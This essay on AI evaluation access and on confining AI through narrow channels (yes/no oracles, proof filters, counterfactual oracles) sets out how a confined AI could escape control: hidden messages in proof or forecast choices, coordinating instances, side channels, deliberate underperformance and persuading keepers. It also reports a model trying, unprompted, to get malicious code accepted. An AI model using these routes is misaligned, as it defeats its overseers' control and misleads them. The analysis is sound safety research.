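Even a model's final text can reveal something about how it was built. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate the number of parameters in closed models from the obscure facts they could recall. A model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened, so it must have stored the answer, and earlier research suggests that models store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

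Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and used 93 open models of known size to relate scores to size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which gave an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

That interval allows for an error of a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to only 8 percentage points on the test. A model can easily lose that many points by declining to answer. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and doesn't take it as evidence that the models shrank.

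The published interval also leaves out some uncertainty about the method. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The re-analysis *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that the code had raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which the re-analysis did not present as reliable either. In reply, Li tried several combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised paper describes it as a coarse instrument.

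*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall depends on how often a topic appears in the training data as well as on the model's size. Together, the two factors explained about 60% of the variation in the results of 16 models. A closed model whose training data covered the tested topics unusually well would therefore look larger than it is.

Even an exact parameter count would be a poor guide to capability. Li found no significant improvement over time in factual recall among models of a given size, but cites research that found the size needed for a given level of reasoning performance halved about every three and a half months.

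### Reasons for withholding access

Developers' most obvious concern is copying by competitors, and the 2024 work on token probabilities shows that this concern is realistic. Charnock and colleagues list several others. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or leak ways around a model's safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising a long evaluation takes employees' time and may delay a release. Training data and records of real use can also contain personal information.

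The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI companies, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. This is standard security advice, but it is hard to apply when an evaluator is looking for an ability that nobody expects, because the evaluator may not know which information is necessary until after seeing it.

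Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can manage most of these risks. An evaluator can use grey-box tools, and some white-box ones, through an API without the weights leaving the developer's computers. Developers can also use temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms for reading sensitive documents. Other industries already rely on such measures. More advanced methods would let evaluators run computations on data they can't see, but these methods still need to become more efficient for large models.

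METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of their intellectual property. It is more critical of the limits of short evaluations before release. METR worries that future models might appear better behaved because they have learned to evade monitoring, and says that ruling this out requires "deep access to internal systems".

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. A developer that keeps the questions could train on them, and later scores would then no longer measure ability. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they do not log or retain evaluators' inputs and outputs.

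Less access is sometimes appropriate. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to use a finished product the way its users do. This works for testing what customers can do with the product's safeguards in place, but it is a poor way to learn what the underlying model could do without them.

### Rules and proposed standards

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Companies that sign must give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including "as appropriate" its internal activity, raw output scores and reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. They must also provide relevant information, computing power and enough time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most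 evaluations, twice what METR had for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

These terms also cover independent outside evaluators. Signatories must involve them unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the signatory searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Signatories may not store or analyze what happens in outside evaluators' tests without permission.

The words "as appropriate" leave room for disagreement. The code defines appropriate measures as those suitable and necessary for their purpose, whether best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer could argue that reading outputs is enough for a particular risk, while an evaluator insists on fine-tuning. Companies may also comply with the underlying law in other ways. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access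 to models, began only on August 2, 2026.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make these terms more concrete:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** combines grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit a step change in capability or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

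METR's recent work doesn't fit neatly into these levels. For Mythos 5.1, it reported having only black-box access to the model, but it received far more information than AL1 requires. A standard that specified model access and information separately would describe such cases better.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss AEF-1, a proposed standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the claim being tested, but someone still has to decide how much is sufficient.

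### Why these cases cannot measure the value of access

We can't tell from published evaluations how many dangerous abilities evaluators miss due to limited access, because developers and evaluators don't assign access at random. A developer may grant more access when a model seems riskier, when it trusts the evaluator or when it expects a favorable result. So if evaluators with deeper access reported more dangerous abilities, the cause could be the access or the choice of models.

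The companies differ too. Among the evaluations listed on the page for METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, those from 2025 without company involvement were all of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. The partnerships listed for that year are with OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their leading models' weights secret. Comparing the two groups would mix the effects of access with differences in the models' origin and ability.

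The closest thing to a controlled comparison of access levels is METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2. For its September 2026 observations, METR relied on API access and some information from Anthropic. Its October assessment covered the same early version of the model and drew on much more internal information. But in October METR was examining how much AI was accelerating research across the whole company, and most of the key evidence isn't public. We therefore can't tell how much of any change in METR's view came from the additional access.

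In a better test, organizers would give several teams the same models, with hidden abilities known to the organizers, and randomly assign each team a level of access. The results would show how often teams at each level missed an ability or reported one the model didn't have, at least for the kinds of concealment the organizers had thought to build in.

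## What the results mean for boxed AI systems and low-bandwidth oracles

Developers limit what outside evaluators see mainly to protect their secrets, whereas the keepers of a boxed AI limit what they themselves see because its output might persuade them to do something dangerous. The proposed designs restrict that output in different ways, so they give the keepers different evidence about what the system can do.

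### Yes-or-no answers

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists several proposed ways to control a highly intelligent oracle: isolating it physically, running it in a simulated world, resetting it after each question, or letting it answer only yes or no. Resets and yes/no answers both make it harder for the oracle to manipulate people. *Thinking Inside the Box* warns that even unselfish keepers are vulnerable, because an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world", including an end to poverty, war or disease. An oracle limited to yes or no can't spell out such an offer.

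Evaluators can test a yes/no oracle on questions whose answers they chose in advance, and twenty correct answers in a row would almost rule out guessing. Resetting the system between questions makes the test more reliable. A system that remembers its earlier answers can spread out deliberate mistakes so that its results resemble those of a weaker system. A system that is reset must answer each question without knowing how it answered the others, although it can still follow a fixed rule, such as failing every question about factoring.

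### A filter that reports only a verdict

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a more ambitious design in the 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* The AI gives a complete mathematical proof to a filter, which checks it and tells the keepers only whether it is valid. The filter accepts proofs for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end of it, so the AI can't signal through its timing. The keepers reward the AI if the proof is valid and destroy it if not, then start a new instance for the next question.

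The filter withholds the proof because a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI could send a message by choosing among them. A choice among 1,024 proofs can carry ten bits, and a long proof leaves room for a much longer message.

The keepers can still obtain a proof without giving the AI this choice. They ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until the filter returns yes. Then they ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0 and, if that fails, one that begins with 1. They find each remaining bit the same way. This takes about two questions per bit and produces the shortest proof the AI could find, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short.

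A trillion-bit proof would take about two trillion questions, but Christiano found a method that takes about 80. The keepers first find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which takes about 40 questions because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion. They then add random constraints, each of which rules out half of all possible proofs. If the AI can find 1,024 valid proofs, one constraint leaves about 512 and ten leave about one. Since the keepers don't know how many proofs there are, they use about 40 more questions to find how many constraints the AI can satisfy.

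Finally, the filter lets the whole proof through. The proof may be a trillion bits long, but the AI can find only one that will pass. The AI can therefore only send that proof or send nothing, so the bandwidth is one bit.

A "yes" from the filter shows that the AI had a valid proof, whatever its motives. The limits on what short proofs can establish don't apply here, because the filter receives the entire proof and only the keepers' channel is narrow. Unless the AI was trying to find a proof, a "no" doesn't show that it couldn't.

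Christiano originally argued that it would be, because each instance would care more about avoiding destruction than about anything it could gain by failing. Commenters objected that the instances might coordinate: some could withhold valid proofs so that the keepers ended up with a different one that contained a hidden message. The instances wouldn't need to communicate, because similar systems could predict each other's choices and arrive at the same plan.

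Christiano eventually accepted the objection and added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all." The argument needed a proof that a rational agent would behave in a certain way, and nobody knew how to prove such statements. His example was an AI that wants its reward but holds back because it suspects it is in a simulation. If the instances do coordinate, each "yes" is still as reliable as the filter, but the keepers can no longer trust any "no" or assume that the AI had no influence over the final proof.

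The commenters also disagreed about how reliable a filter can be. One first estimated that good software has one error per million lines, then revised this to one per 10,000. At the higher rate, a 1,000-line proof checker would have about a 10% chance of containing an error, though not necessarily one that an AI could exploit. Another commenter argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible. Others replied that the theorem limits what a system can prove, whereas a checker only has to verify the proof it receives.

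### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the list of permitted answers L. One way to build L is to estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only shorter ones. If K is six bits, for example, the keepers can permit the 32 five-bit messages.

The oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its current answer. An oracle that also optimized for later rewards could give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

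The same problem can arise with two oracles. Keepers who trust only five-bit messages but need a ten-bit answer could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Even if all 32 five-bit messages are safe, some of the 1,024 combinations might not be, and the oracles could collude to produce one of those. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe if the keepers can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. This works for a long proof whose lemmas a program can check separately. When the keepers can check only the complete answer, they risk collusion and can't tell from a wrong answer which oracle failed.

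An answer can carry much more information than it gives about the oracle's ability. In the 2019 post *Contest*, Stuart Armstrong described an oracle that names one of a million possible research projects. The keepers fund that project and another chosen at random. After a year, the oracle gets its reward if the keepers judge that its choice did better.

An oracle needs about 20 bits to name one project in a million. If its keepers fund that project and a random one, then compare them after a year, an oracle that guessed would win half the time, so a win provides at most one bit of evidence that the oracle can judge research. If they funded nine random projects for comparison, a guessing oracle would come first one time in ten, and a win would provide up to 3.3 bits. Getting better evidence about this ability therefore requires more money for comparison projects rather than a wider channel.

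A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most, investors may buy those shares and push up the price. The keepers would then overestimate how well the oracle can predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

### Answers that earn a reward only when nobody reads them

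Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length. Most of the time, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, in what they call an erasure event, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

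The best evidence of the oracle's ability comes from erasure events, which are rare by design. If they happen on 1% of questions, 1,000 questions produce only about ten graded answers. If evaluators read those grades, the oracle could also influence people in the cases where the design assumes it can't. Giving evaluators a single pass/fail verdict on a whole batch of answers would limit this influence to one bit per batch.

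The keepers could instead compare the published answers with what happened, but this can make a perfect oracle look inaccurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an oracle that predicted the profits of 26 companies. When it published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, it actually earned 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero in erasure events, when nobody read its predictions, but not when people read them.

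### Probabilities instead of decisions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities.

A probability rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so its bandwidth is about 6.7 bits. The keepers can check whether events that the system considers 90% likely happen 90% of the time. If they do, and the keepers would otherwise have given each event a 50% chance, each of these forecasts provides an average of 0.53 bits of evidence that the system knows more than the keepers. A yes/no answer with 90% accuracy provides the same amount.

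Much of the remaining bandwidth is very hard to check. To distinguish a true rate of 90% from 91% by two standard errors, the keepers would need about 3,600 forecasts with known results. A system with hidden goals could therefore hide a message in the last digit of its forecasts for a long time without becoming noticeably less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10% would leave less room for a message but would also remove some useful detail.

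If the system has no goals, its failures are much more informative. A forecast of 50% would then reflect ignorance, and after enough such forecasts the keepers could conclude that the system lacked an ability. But they would need evidence from its design and training that it had no goals, because a system that hid its knowledge could also answer 50%.

### Testing uses the same channel

Forty yes/no answers form a 40-bit message, whether the keepers ask the questions to use the system or to test it. About 1.1 trillion such messages are possible, too many for anyone to inspect. If the keepers trust only five bits in total, they can read only five yes/no answers from a system that might plan across questions. If they initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system has an ability, five correct answers raise that probability to only about 3%.

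Using questions with known answers largely solves this problem. The keepers learn nothing from correct answers except that the system can produce them, as in a zero-knowledge proof, so the system can send a message only by making mistakes. A filter can then grade all forty answers and report one verdict for the whole test.

The pass mark should allow for honest errors. A capable system with 90% accuracy would get all forty answers right only 1.5% of the time. With a pass mark of 32, it would pass about 98% of the time, while a guesser would pass about once in 11,000 attempts. A pass would then provide more than 13 bits of evidence that the system is capable rather than guessing, even though the verdict is a single bit. Keepers who initially gave the system a 1 in 1,000 chance of being capable would raise that to about 92% after a pass.

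This tolerance for errors makes the filter more important, because if the keepers read the individual answers, a capable system could pass and still choose which questions to get wrong.

| What the keepers see | Messages the system can choose from | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| All forty answers | 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
| All forty answers, if the system wants to pass | 100 million | 26.6 bits |
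| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |

With the filter, the system can choose only whether to pass or fail. The keepers still can't trust a failure, because the system may have chosen it. The filter therefore makes it safer to show that an ability is present, but no easier to show that one is absent.

When the keepers ask questions they can't answer themselves, they have to read the replies, which uses bandwidth. They can discourage false answers by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Suppose they know the answers to twenty of forty questions, and the system can't tell which twenty. If it lies on five questions at random, it has only about a 2% chance of avoiding all the known ones. This method works best with a system that rarely makes honest mistakes, and it fails if the system can recognize the test questions.

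### How long a dangerous message must be

Most of these designs depend on K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and nobody has measured it. The closest evidence comes from persuasion experiments, some of which vary how much an AI writes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. On political issues, the AI systems changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In one experiment, the AI had to write replies of about the same length as a debater's, at about the same speed.

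| Persuader | Words per reply | Time before reply | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | 13.9 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | About 9.7 points |
| Debaters coached with the help of the AI | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |

The limits eliminated the AI's advantage over the debaters, but the AI lost only about 30% of its persuasive effect while writing 81% fewer words per reply. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

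The AI also affected behavior. In a separate experiment, it persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The average change in political opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Even a short-lived effect could make a boxed AI dangerous, because it might need to persuade its keepers only long enough for them to make one bad decision.

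Other experiments suggest that a single message can be nearly as effective as a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than one 200-word message, which implies that the message alone changed opinions by about 7 points. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that interaction was much more persuasive than a single generic message. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the greater length of AI messages explained only part of their advantage, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included several explanations at once.

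None of these results is close to setting a value for K. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, included a concise condition in which the AI wrote 52% fewer words, but it states that its conditions do not bracket a minimum effective dose. Even the limited AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment wrote about 350 words per conversation. With an alphabet of 27 characters, a text of that length has a bandwidth of roughly 10,000 bits, or 2,000 times that of a five-bit answer. The experiments therefore show that an AI limited to short paragraphs is still persuasive, but they do not show what it could do with five bits.

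These experiments also measure the average change of opinion among paid volunteers, whereas K depends on the most effective message for one particular reader. Keepers may be harder to persuade than volunteers because they have rules to follow and expect manipulation. But a future system may be much more persuasive than those tested.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, this had changed support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes,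 the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, since the persuasive chatbot never mentioned the subject to 40% of the people who had it. In a related test, Velez and colleagues told people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favorably. That changed attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. For a boxed AI, this suggests that it matters who chooses the subject. Keepers who ask an oracle how they should manage it give it a direct opening to persuade them, which it would rarely get if they asked only about prime numbers.

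*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. However, AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test that summer in which a model, without permission, tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The incident shows that a model can attempt to manipulate people without being told to, though a single incident doesn't show how often models would succeed.

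A very short answer may also influence people without any argument. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. Keepers who trust an oracle might act on a one-word answer that they would have questioned if it came from a colleague.

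K therefore depends on both the system and what the readers will do with its answer. If the keepers have agreed to manufacture whichever of two drugs the oracle recommends, one bit determines which drug patients receive. A short list of answers is safe only if the keepers would accept the consequences of every answer on it. With 32 possible answers, they can check each one, which may be a better safeguard than estimating K.

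### Checked proofs as a filter

Mathematics is now the clearest case in which a filter can return a useful verdict. In 2017, producing a proof that a computer could check was often harder than the most rigorous work in pure mathematics, and people used such proofs mainly to verify hardware and critical software. That year, Sarma and Hay recommended connecting proof checkers to computer algebra systems, which they regarded as primitive mathematical oracles.

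AI systems have since made it much easier to produce checkable proofs. OpenAI published several in the autumn of 2026, including one for the Navier–Stokes problem. The formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis covers Christiano's example from 2010. A proof checker can therefore judge work at the limits of mathematics. OpenAI's proofs show that the checking works, but they don't show that anyone has confined a system in this way, because OpenAI published them in full.

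For this kind of filter to be safe, the keepers should write the formal statement themselves. If the AI chose what to prove, its choice of theorem could carry a message.

A verdict is most useful when the keepers already have everything else they need. If they have written a program and want to know whether it can ever crash, a trustworthy "no" is nearly as good as the whole proof. Mathematicians would lose more if a filter reported only "valid", because a proof often introduces ideas that matter more than the theorem. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also made great progress on a broader conjecture, which mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

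The same verdict on a famous open problem would be very strong evidence of ability, because it would show that the system was better at this kind of mathematics than anyone who had tried the problem.

Most other work lacks a checker this simple. The keepers could use a second AI model to filter an essay, a business plan or a drug design, but that model might be persuadable. In experiments with AI models as the listeners, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that longer arguments were generally more persuasive. An AI filter reads everything the keepers have chosen not to read, so a confined system that could mislead the filter would control its verdict.

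### Whether the restriction is worth its cost

The best argument for a narrow channel is that its limit holds however intelligent the system is. A one-bit channel allows only two possible messages, whether or not anyone understands the AI, so the keepers can decide in advance how to respond to each. Methods that depend on reading a system's reasoning or understanding its goals can't offer this kind of guarantee. With planted questions and a filter, the keepers can also get strong evidence of many abilities while reading only one bit.

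The guarantee covers only the channel the keepers have counted. Christiano's fixed reporting time removes one side channel, but a real computer also uses power, gives off heat and produces error messages, and an observer could get information from any of these. Physical isolation and fixed procedures can reduce such leaks, but the keepers would still have to show that they had not missed any, which again means proving that something is absent.

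Keepers also give up much of what makes a powerful AI useful. Armstrong writes that making these oracles safe means people can no longer ask them whatever they like or discuss a question to clarify it. An oracle limited to five bits can choose among 32 drugs that chemists have already designed, but it can't describe a new one.

This loss creates pressure to widen the channel, especially if competitors use similar systems without a box. Even one extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. Going from five bits to ten increases the number of answers to check from 32 to 1,024, and at 20 bits there are more than a million. Christiano, who did not consider boxing a good idea, asked whether someone careful enough to confine such a system would have one before someone careless did. Companies routinely connect AI agents to the internet, and boxing one system does not protect people from the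 others.

The most serious objection for an evaluator is that the keepers may never learn enough to decide when a wider channel is safe. A wider channel is more dangerous if the system is very persuasive, so the keepers would want to measure its persuasiveness first. But one-bit tests are poorly suited to measuring it, and letting people read the system's writing would already widen the channel.

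A narrow channel is most useful when the keepers don't need to widen it. They might confine a system permanently to checking proofs about software, for example, and never need to know how persuasive it is. The channel is less useful to keepers who plan to start with one bit and gradually allow more, because they would expect a long record of harmless short answers both from a safe system and from a dangerous one waiting for a wider channel. They would need other evidence before each increase, such as the results of further training or an examination of the system's internals.
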